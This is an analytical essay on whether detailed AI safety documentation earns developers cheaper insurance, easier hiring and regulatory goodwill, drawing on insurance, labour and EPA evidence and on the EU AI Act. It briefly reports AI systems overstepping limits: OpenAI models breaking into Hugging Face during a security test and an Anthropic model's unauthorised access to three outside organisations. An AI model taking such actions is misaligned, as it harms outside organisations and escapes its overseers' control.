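*The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026), a consultant's guide from March, says that companies with documented AI governance pay an estimated 10 to 20% less for insurance than companies without it. It attributes the estimate to "industry analyst projections" but doesn't name the analysts or an insurer that gives the discount, even though it says elsewhere that the numbers "are not theoretical".

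Other sources make similar claims with no better support. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* advertises software for measuring AI risk, but doesn't name an insurer that would charge the software's users less. MarketScale presents only a proposal that companies with measurable governance should qualify for lower premiums.

No insurer appears to have published a 10 to 20% discount for documented AI governance. An insurer could have included one in a rate filing with a state regulator without advertising it, and underwriters may give individual clients a better price. Armilla's account of its methods makes some discount plausible, but companies have no good basis for budgeting for 10 to 20%.

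Sneider's estimate of the payback time is also optimistic. The guide says a governance programme costs $15,000 to $45,000 and can pay for itself at the next renewal, even if only one type of policy gets cheaper. A company that spends $100,000 a year on four policies would save $10,000 to $20,000 a year if the discount applied to all of them. If it applied only to one $25,000 policy, the company would save $2,500 to $5,000 a year and take three to 18 years to recover the cost.

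The documents in the guide are also mostly ones that a business writes about its own use of AI, such as a list of AI tools, a signed policy for staff, training records and board minutes. One of the 20 questions is about how the business vets its AI suppliers, which a model developer could help answer. A system card would add little, though, because the recommended answer covers data rights, subcontractors, limits on training, service levels and audit rights, much like a corporate security review.

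Cowbell's published discounts for ordinary cyber cover are for using particular security services, so a customer can't earn them by describing its defences well. British customers get 12% off if they use the security company Sophos's managed monitoring service and 8% off if they use a related product, according to Sophos's *Cowbell*. Cowbell can also read security data directly from some customers' systems.

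### Insurance for the developers themselves

Unlike the hospitals, banks and software firms that use their models, frontier developers can't get enough cover from insurers at any normal price. CSIS, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon by October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount, and the company paid it from its own funds. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

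This limits how much a discount could be worth. OpenAI's premium isn't public, but suppose it pays 5% of the $300 million limit, or $15 million a year. A 20% discount would save it $3 million, well short of the $10 million assumed earlier for preparing one model's documents. The premium would have to be about 17% of the limit for the discount to cover that sum. Documentation might help a developer more if it persuaded insurers to raise the limit, so that the policy covered larger losses. But insurers seem reluctant to do that mainly because they fear enormous or simultaneous claims, and a better description of the model only partly addresses that fear.

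OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A developer that insures itself keeps the money it saves by avoiding accidents, so it has a direct reason to make its models safer. It doesn't need to publish a polished safety document to get this coverage. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, may take on part of a captive's risk and ask for evidence of safety, but the developer can share that privately.

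Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. These developers promise to defend customers against some copyright claims, but not against claims for injury or discrimination. A company that pays OpenAI $50,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a bad answer could recover no more than 1% of its loss under the cap, and it may turn to its own insurer for the rest.

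A developer's public documentation is most likely to be useful to its customers' insurers, because customers usually can't inspect the model and thousands of them could give their insurers the same system card. Some insurers avoid the inspection problem by covering only companies that control their own AI. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement, for example, covers businesses that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

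Insurers also doubt that existing tests measure what they need to know. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June that developers' evaluations weren't designed for underwriting and prioritise performance over behaviour in real conditions (Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). An underwriter would want to know how often an AI agent makes costly mistakes in a client's accounts department and how large the losses are. Proeve knows of no public demonstration of a link between AI test scores and the frequency and size of claims.

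Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at Gallagher Re, said that a model "cannot be meaningfully priced" if nobody can evaluate it independently, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Gallagher Re's main example was Anthropic's Mythos, because only vetted partners could use it. Anthropic published 319 pages about Fable and Mythos that same month, but more documentation wouldn't have met Pocock's objection, which was about access to the model.

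In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. CSIS notes that the two companies had no contract with each other that could settle who should pay. Security chiefs were later advised to check how their insurance policies define a "user", because a policy that defines it as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does. Verisk had confirmed it was drafting exclusions for AI agents even before OpenAI acknowledged its role.

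### What cyber insurance rewarded

Much of the insurance industry expects AI insurance to develop the way cyber insurance did. The first narrow cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s. Insurers then excluded digital losses from ordinary policies, and a separate cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

In a 2025 analysis that Sneider summarises, the broker Marsh McLennan compared cyber insurance questionnaires from thousands of organisations with insurance claims and found some connection between the answers and losses.

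| Security measure | Associated difference |
|---|---|
| Login protection that resists phishing, compared with standard multi-factor login | 9% lower likelihood of a breach |
| Each 25% increase in the use of software that detects attacks on devices | 10% lower likelihood of a breach |
| A tested plan for responding to incidents | 13% lower likelihood of a serious cyber event |

These differences are modest, and the measures may not have caused them, because companies that take one precaution often take others. The response plan is the measure closest to safety documentation, but the figure is for plans that companies had tested, so it is weak evidence about plans that were written and never read again.

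The results help show how large a discount an insurer could justify. In the earlier example, expected losses made up $10,000 of a $16,700 premium, so a 13% fall in expected losses would save $1,300, or about 8% of the premium. To justify a discount of 10 to 20% from lower losses alone, an insurer would have to believe that documented governance was associated with losses 17 to 33% lower, which would make it a better sign of safety than any measure in the table. A smaller reduction could be enough if documented governance also reduced the insurer's margin for uncertainty.

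The insurer Coalition reports that 82% of cyber claims involved organisations without multi-factor login. Interpreting this figure requires knowing what share of Coalition's customers lacked multi-factor login. If that share was also 82%, customers without it made claims at the same rate as customers with it.

Some evidence links stronger controls to cheaper cover. Sneider cites broker data from 2025 and 2026 in which premiums stayed flat or fell by up to 10% for clients with strong controls. The guide's forecast for clients without documented controls is a rise of 15 to 20%, but that figure may instead describe growth in total cyber insurance sales, because the guide's source list puts it next to a $23 billion forecast for the whole cyber market.

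Self-reported answers were a weak basis for pricing cyber insurance. Proeve, who used to work at a cyber insurance agency, had the impression that about half the applicants who ticked "yes" for multi-factor login hadn't set it up properly. The wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 finally pushed insurers to check for themselves. They could scan a client's internet connections from outside for some weaknesses, but an outside scan of a company's AI agent wouldn't show which payments it can approve or who checks them.

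Clients and insurers can both have reasons to avoid detail. Clients worry that an insurer will use what they disclose to dispute a claim later. An insurer that finds a weakness in a client's systems and does nothing may face a claim itself, so Proeve says it can be "better not to know". A company that sends its insurer a full account of its AI failures might get a better price, but it might also give the insurer evidence for refusing a claim.

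### Could insurers come to reward safety?

Insurers have made other technologies safer. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules. In 1959, car insurers set up an institute whose crash tests influence how manufacturers design cars. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* compares good AI governance to seatbelts and smoke detectors, and argues that insurers can use existing frameworks instead of inventing their own.

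Customers would probably pay for insurance that explicitly covers generative AI. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. An insurer that could reliably tell safe systems from dangerous ones could charge less than its competitors to insure the safe ones. Its competitors would be left with the riskier systems and would have to raise their prices or learn to make the same distinction. Detailed documentation might then become valuable quite quickly, at least where it helped insurers make that distinction.

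CSIS wants the government to speed this up by collecting AI incident reports in a national database and licensing independent organisations to check AI systems. The database would give insurers some of the loss records they lack, and the checks would give them evidence beyond what clients tell them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has gone further and called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. Developers would then have to satisfy an insurer before they could operate, but someone would first have to raise enough capital to cover them.

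The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cyber policy researcher Josephine Wolff are more sceptical about insurers as regulators. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, they concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. The insurers' requirements were often shallow and their enforcement inconsistent. An AI insurer that demanded thorough evidence could likewise lose clients to one that used a two-page form, especially before there had been any large claims from which to judge the two approaches.

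Even the successful examples give little support to the idea that insurers will reward long documents. Crash ratings come from an independent laboratory that crashes the cars, so a manufacturer can't improve its rating by writing more about safety. If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers will reward systems that do well in outside tests. Good internal records would help a developer prepare for those tests and fix the problems they found, but the developer wouldn't have to publish those records.

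Insurers also have limited reason to care about the worst disasters. An insurer that has sold $300 million of cover loses $300 million whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $1 trillion. It has reason to care how likely a disaster is, but not to pay extra for work that would keep a $1 billion disaster from growing. CSIS also proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, which would shift more of the extreme risk from insurers to the government. Insurers would then have even less reason to reward tests for catastrophic dangers, unless the government made those tests a condition of the backstop.

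## Whether safety documentation helps to hire and keep staff

A developer's staff may be the group most likely to reward a thorough safety report, because many AI researchers worry about disasters that customers and insurers have little commercial reason to pay to prevent. In experiments with temporary workers, a few sentences about an employer's good works attracted more applicants and lowered the pay they asked for, but those workers didn't read anything like a system card. At frontier developers, pay, shares and company growth explain much of why staff move, and employees who speak out mostly talk about decisions, resources and the freedom to raise concerns.

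### How a document could attract people

People often accept less money for a job they like better. A researcher who fears dangerous AI might take lower pay at a careful company, apply there first or stay longer. Outsiders can't easily tell which companies are careful, but a system card provides some evidence.

Suppose a researcher would give up $50,000 a year in pay to work for a developer that takes safety seriously, and thinks there is a 70% chance that a company does. If the company's system card raises that estimate to 80%, the job is worth $5,000 a year more to this researcher. The card adds nothing for a candidate who was already certain or who doesn't care about safety. A card that revealed careless testing would make the job less attractive.

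Frontier AI is a small field, so applicants can often learn how a company handles safety by asking a former colleague who works there. Existing staff need safety documentation even less, because they know whether managers delayed a launch when a test went badly. Documentation should therefore help more with hiring people than with keeping them. Misleading documentation could drive staff away, since they would be the first to notice.

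A long system card may also appeal to the people who write it. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, cites research showing that scientists accept lower pay from employers who let them do and publish science, and that better-qualified scientists will give up more pay to publish. A safety researcher whose experiment takes up ten pages of a system card has a public record of that work. This would be a reward for detail itself, because a two-page card has no room to describe the experiment.

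### What happens when employers advertise good works

Burbano ran two experiments on freelance sites, with workers who didn't know they were in a study. The first, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small online tasks, covered 434 people in the United States who had applied to interpret an image for up to 30 cents. While they waited to hear whether they qualified, about four-fifths of them read about the employer's donations to charity. All 434 then stated the lowest payment they would accept. Burbano drew the actual payment at random, as in the privacy-label bidding described earlier, so workers had no reason to exaggerate.

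Workers who had read about the employer's charitable donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others, but this 11% difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than the rest, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. Workers who took the donations as a sign that the employer was trustworthy also asked for less, so they may have been thinking about their own treatment as much as about charity.

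Burbano also checked whether any extra text would have the same effect. In a separate test, the charity message changed workers' attitudes to the company but a similar amount of neutral information about the company did not, which suggests that length alone doesn't impress people.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers on the site Elance bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Some of them read that the company wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". Those who read this bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the $130.59 that the others bid. A few very high bids account for much of the gap. Leaving out extreme bids and adjusting for differences between the bidders reduces it to about $30. The start-up gave no evidence for its good intentions, and the same message promised customers excellent service, which may also have affected the bids.

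Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry company and advertised short-term jobs on Craigslist in 12 US cities. The 1,103 people who replied received an email with more details and a randomly assigned pay offer of $11 or $15 an hour. About half the emails also said, in four extra sentences, that some clients worked for charitable causes, such as better education for underprivileged children, and that the company charged those clients only what the work cost.

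| Hourly wage | Applied after the ordinary email | Applied after the email with four extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

On average, the four sentences raised the application rate by 8.4 percentage points, or 24%. That is about three-quarters of the effect of a $4 raise. With roughly 550 people in each group, the usual 95% interval runs from about 3 to 14 points. (The paper prints a much narrower range, which is hard to reconcile with the margins it gives for the separate groups.)

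The message also seems to have attracted better workers. Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 of the applicants and estimated that those recruited with the charity message took about 15% less time per image and were slightly more accurate. They calculated that this effect alone would cover the cost of a $1 million annual programme of good works at a company with at least 411 such workers.

The employers achieved these large effects by describing their good works in a few lines, which casts some doubt on the claim that employers benefit from giving more detail. They didn't discuss dangers or report unflattering test results, both of which Anthropic includes in its system cards. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is the mission statement on its careers page, which takes very little effort to write. Neither study compared a brief account of an employer's conduct with a thorough one.

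The applicants also knew almost nothing else about these companies, whereas a candidate for a job at Google or Anthropic has probably followed the company for years. The effect of the difference in pay is less clear. A researcher with offers worth millions has more money to lose by choosing on principle than a data-entry worker does, but can also more easily afford to lose it.

### Who stays and who moves

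Anthropic is ahead of its main rivals in the available figures on staff movements. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many recruits were still at each company after two years. Later that year it counted how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost, and OODA Loop summarised the results. Zeki Data, a British data company, made a similar count for researchers and advanced engineers, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

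| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google as a whole) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire and Zeki both rank Anthropic first for people hired per person lost, but one puts the figure below three and the other at 22. They count different kinds of staff, and both rely on public information, which can be incomplete.

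Fast growth also raises these ratios. According to Zeki, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Suppose each company starts the year with 1,000 of them and loses 100 during the year. To grow at those rates, Anthropic would have to hire 1,620 people, OpenAI 1,070 and DeepMind 370. Their ratios of hires to departures would be about 16, 11 and 4, even though staff were equally likely to leave all three.

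Differences in size distort the figures on direct moves too. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. If a company with 4,000 engineers and one with 1,000 each lost 1% of their engineers to the other, the ratio of moves would be 4 to 1 even though neither was more attractive. Size probably doesn't account for all of Anthropic's lead, but it makes the lead look larger.

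Two-year retention is a better measure because it doesn't depend directly on a company's size or growth, but it doesn't follow documentation very closely. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, early in the period that SignalFire studied, yet it kept a smaller share of its recruits than DeepMind did. Anthropic's and DeepMind's retention rates were only two percentage points apart.

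### Pay, shares and research freedom

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to autonomy, flexible working and a culture that welcomes unusual thinkers, and notes that engineers like to work on products they use themselves. SignalFire's follow-up article, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), puts Anthropic's mission first among the reasons. SignalFire produced it with Nick Lewis, who led Anthropic's recruitment of sales and other commercial staff.

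Lewis said that Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview and rejects even very strong candidates who don't share its mission, so its high retention must partly reflect whom it hires. Lewis also praised the company's internal openness, including regular question sessions with leaders and detailed reviews of failed experiments. Staff may value these reviews highly, but Anthropic can share them internally without publishing them.

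The article doesn't mention system cards, although Lewis wanted to make Anthropic sound attractive and would have had good reason to bring them up if candidates often did. About 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted, compared with 95% for commercial roles. If long safety reports persuaded people to join, technical candidates would probably accept more often, since they are more likely to read them. However, they probably also have more competing offers, which could explain their lower acceptance rate.

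In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed pride in staff who had refused $100 million offers from Meta, Fortune (2025) reported. But employees who leave a fast-growing company usually give up shares they haven't yet earned, so refusing Meta may have cost them much less than $100 million. A year later, a source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new staff joining for the money rather than the mission.

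The Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers who want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. Some also want to earn as much as they can before AI takes over more of their work. Others care most about computing power, influence over what a company builds, or the freedom to follow their own technical approach.

The best evidence that publishing matters to staff comes from DeepMind. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have contributed to the fall. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers and made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. A scientist who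 wanted to publish such work would have a clear reason to prefer a company with long, candid system cards.

However, Google was also reorganising DeepMind around its Gemini models during those years, and some researchers who had joined to do open-ended science didn't want to build products. Five current and former employees interviewed by Nolan gave reasons for the departures that had nothing to do with safety reports: cash offers from rivals, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, poor morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

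Where departing staff went also suggests that safety was only one consideration. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, which was known for large cash offers, attracted nearly as many people as Anthropic.

Influence is another reason for staff to join Anthropic, based on its October prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to keep the company to its public mission. A researcher who wants a say in how AI develops might value that more than any safety document. Mowshowitz also reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it can compete on pay as well as mission.

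### What staff ask for in public

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI research if necessary. The signatories wanted better security, stronger oversight and time to deal with risks, and they thought competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, doesn't ask companies to publish longer safety reports.

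The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's, which fits the idea that people worried about AI choose an employer they consider careful. But Amodei and several other founders also signed, and employees may find it easier to sign a letter that their chief executive supports. The figures also can't show how the signatories formed their opinion of Anthropic.

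Several signatories added their own statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to asking for better documentation. Wolfe wanted more transparency about training, the internal use of models, risks and safeguards, so that the public and policymakers could make informed decisions, but added that transparency alone wouldn't solve an international race. Another OpenAI employee wanted more resources for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. A longer report on today's tests wouldn't resolve the concern of a Google DeepMind signatory, who pointed out that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

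Anthropic endorsed the letter, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down unilaterally. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants everything else to apply to the whole industry. An employee who signed the letter because of the danger might care more about that position than about anything in the next system card.

Earlier staff letters were also mostly about companies' conduct. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning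 Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The 2024 letter gives some support to the case for documentation, because its signatories also doubted that companies would voluntarily share what they knew about risks and safeguards.

Two people who left OpenAI that year show how much candour and resources can matter to staff. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling very capable AI, said that safety had taken second place to new products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike moved to Anthropic and signed the July 2026 letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of the family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped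 the threat. Kokotajlo took that risk to keep the right to speak, which is different from wanting the company to publish a longer card.

Researchers notice when a safety report is missing. After xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised it publicly. Both worked for competitors, but they were also the sort of people xAI might have wanted to hire. Marks acknowledged that other developers' practices had problems too, but said those developers at least did some safety testing before release and documented it. He was objecting to the lack of any report, so a fairly short one might have satisfied him.

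### How small a gain would be enough

Documentation probably accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's advantage in hiring. Its founders' reputation, its safety research, its stand against the Pentagon and the value of its shares would still attract people even if its system cards were only 50 pages long. The cards may strengthen the company's reputation by giving candidates something to check, but many candidates will decide without reading them.

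Even a small effect could be valuable, though, because AI staff are so expensive. Anthropic published system cards in June, September and November 2026, a rate of about five a year. At the $10 million per card assumed in the earlier break-even example, five cards would cost $50 million a year to prepare. If Anthropic's 5,567 staff cost an average of $1 million each, as in the same example, the company would recover that amount if the cards let it pay staff 0.9% less than it otherwise would.

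Better staff retention could also cover the cost of system cards. A two-year retention rate of 80% means that about 11% of staff leave each year, or roughly 590 people at Anthropic's current size. If replacing each one costs $1 million, about one in twelve of them, or 50 people, would have to stay because of the cards. That seems a lot for a document that tells staff what they already know. But a few staff are worth far more than $1 million. Keeping one researcher of the kind Meta offered $100 million could cover two years of system cards, and such a person might well care about publishing safety research.

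Anthropic could test the effect on hiring by sending some candidates a detailed safety report with their job offer and others a short summary, then comparing how many accept. But 88% of technical candidates already accept, so reliably detecting a rise to 89% would take about 16,000 offers in each group, nearly three times the number of people the company employs.

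## How regulators and courts treat companies that disclose more

American factories that reported their own environmental violations later received 17% fewer inspections. This is good evidence that regulators can reward openness, though not that they reward longer documents. The record in AI is short and less encouraging. The European Union promises easier compliance to developers that sign its code of practice, but it has questioned two signatories about safety incidents. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in the month the company published its 319-page system card. In court, developers' own warnings about AI have been used as evidence against them.

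### What goodwill would be worth

A regulator that trusts a company can inspect it less often, fine it less, approve its products sooner or give it more say over new rules. The monetary value of the first three can be estimated roughly from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin in the third quarter of 2026. The examples in the table are assumptions.

| Form of goodwill | Example | Gain in profit |
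|---|---|---|
| Fewer inspections | One fewer evaluation a year, each costing $2 million in staff time and legal fees | $2 million a year |
| Lighter penalties | The yearly chance of a fine worth 3% of annual revenue falls from 2% to 1% | About $20 million a year |
| Faster approval | A model that adds 10% to revenue comes out two weeks sooner | At least $28 million per model |

In the earlier break-even example, preparing one model's documents costs $10 million, or $50 million a year at Anthropic's rate of release. Fewer inspections and lighter penalties together wouldn't cover that, but faster approval would. However, most AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so regulators often have no approval to speed up.

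The value of influence over rules is harder to estimate. A developer that has explained its tests clearly may persuade officials to adopt them as the standard, so that its rivals would have to change their methods and it would not. However, it could gain much of this influence by explaining its tests in private meetings, without publishing the details.

### Factories that turned themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy in 1995. If a company finds a violation, reports it promptly, fixes it and takes steps to prevent another, EPA reduces or waives the penalty. EPA also gives some assurance, though not a firm one, that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

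EPA never promised fewer inspections to facilities that reported their own violations. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether regulators inspected them less often anyway, using Clean Air Act inspections. They matched each facility that reported a violation with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. Without this matching, the comparison would have been misleading, because companies are more likely to report violations when they fear getting caught, for instance after a recent inspection.

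This gave them 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had reported a violation. They followed the facilities for up to five years afterwards and used difference-in-differences, the method Liang and colleagues applied to model cards. They also counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, to see whether the facilities had become safer.

| Facilities that reported a violation | Change in inspections | Change in accidental releases |
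|---|---|---|
| All | −17% | −20% |
| Clean record over the previous two years | −23% | −23% |
| Poor record | No detectable change | No detectable change |

All the changes are relative to matched facilities that hadn't reported anything. Regulators reduced their scrutiny of the facilities that became safer and kept watching the others, so their trust seems to have been well placed. Toffel and Short (2011) concluded in the published version of the study that the companies had earned the reduced scrutiny.

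This evidence is much stronger than anything available for AI, but it doesn't measure a reward for detail. Toffel and Short compared facilities that reported a violation with facilities that didn't, and they counted a two-page report the same as a long one. A company using the policy also had to audit itself regularly, so regulators may have been responding to the audits.

Toffel and Short explain the effect as a signal. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if bad companies have too much to lose by copying it. Signing a code of conduct carries little risk, so it is weak evidence that a company is good. Reporting a violation is riskier, because the regulator might respond by watching the company more closely. By that reasoning, the most persuasive passages in a system card are the admissions, such as Anthropic's statement that a model is less honest under pressure. Another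 50 pages of favourable results would be less persuasive, because publishing them adds little risk.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported under the Audit Policy were typically minor compared with those EPA discovered, and more often concerned reporting duties than emissions. The policy excluded violations that caused serious actual harm and repeats of recent violations. An AI developer whose agents had broken into another company's computers probably wouldn't have qualified under similar terms.

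A developer with a history of incidents might also gain less from openness, as facilities with poor records seem to have done, though some evidence from hazardous-waste sites suggests that such facilities gained more. Either way, regulators already knew how to inspect factories and had years of records on them, while AI regulators don't yet have that experience or comparable records.

If an AI developer faced five evaluations a year at $2 million each, a 17% reduction would save it $1.7 million a year. That would easily pay for an honest letter to the regulator about a fault, but not for a much longer system card.

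Companies may also receive some of the benefit for polluting less. Innes and Sam (2008) discuss lighter scrutiny as a motive for cutting pollution voluntarily. A regulator that reduces scrutiny after such a cut is rewarding lower emissions, and the company's report matters only as proof of them.

### What Europe offers developers that sign its code

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires them to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk.

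The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Much of this documentation goes to the regulator in private, so any goodwill it earns wouldn't be a reward for publishing a system card.

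The European Commission describes several benefits for developers that sign:

- They can use the code to show that they comply with the law.
- The Commission will concentrate on whether they follow the code.
- They benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their methods.
- They can comment on proposed updates to the code.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on how to apply the code consistently. This gives them modest influence over the rules.

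Signing the code of practice was most useful in the first year. According to the European Commission, the AI Office promised that until August 2026 it would treat signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency has ended, but signing can still affect a fine. *Article 101* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code of practice when setting the amount. It gives no percentage, so a developer can't calculate any reduction in advance.

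A developer that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the law. The Commission expects it to explain how its measures do so, perhaps by comparing them with the code point by point. The developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, and the AI Office will typically need more detail from it. A developer could therefore sign partly to avoid writing so much. This rewards using the standard format, and developers aren't promised anything extra for going well beyond it.

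By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta wasn't on the list. The signatories' public documentation varies widely, but they all qualify for the same official benefits.

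### European enforcement since August

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A small team has good reason to spend less time on developers it trusts, as EPA's inspectors did. But developers have less reason to admit faults to a regulator that seems unlikely to detect those faults.

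The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He ​says it now expects developers to have drafted their documents and either signed the code or complied in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered security, safety and copyright, but that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, wouldn't name the recipients.

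OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers the office questioned. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats their cases as the first test of the new rules. The cases concern two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code and volunteered documents about the incident. The AI Office considered those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Signing evidently doesn't prevent questions after a serious incident, and it shouldn't.

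If the office sent the formal requests because the first documents were too thin, more detail might have spared the companies from them. Answering a request takes lawyers and engineers away from other work, and a company can be fined for giving incorrect information. But the office might have sent requests however much the companies had volunteered, because it was using its powers for the first time and wanted to establish them. Legal experts also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

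It is too early to tell whether signatories get better treatment. To find out, researchers would need to know how many requests Meta received compared with Google, for example, and how much work each request took. xAI offers an even clearer comparison because it signed one chapter and refused two. If the promised benefits are real, xAI should face more questions about copyright than other developers, but no more about safety. No one can check this until the Commission publishes its requests, or at least a count of them.

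Critics in Europe mostly complain of too little enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. If the Commission rarely fines anyone, the prospect of a lighter fine is worth little to companies that disclose more.

### Documents that California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and states the extent to which outside evaluators were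 involved.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that made it similar to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

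| Law | Main documents | Largest penalty | Stated benefit of doing more |
|---|---|---|---|
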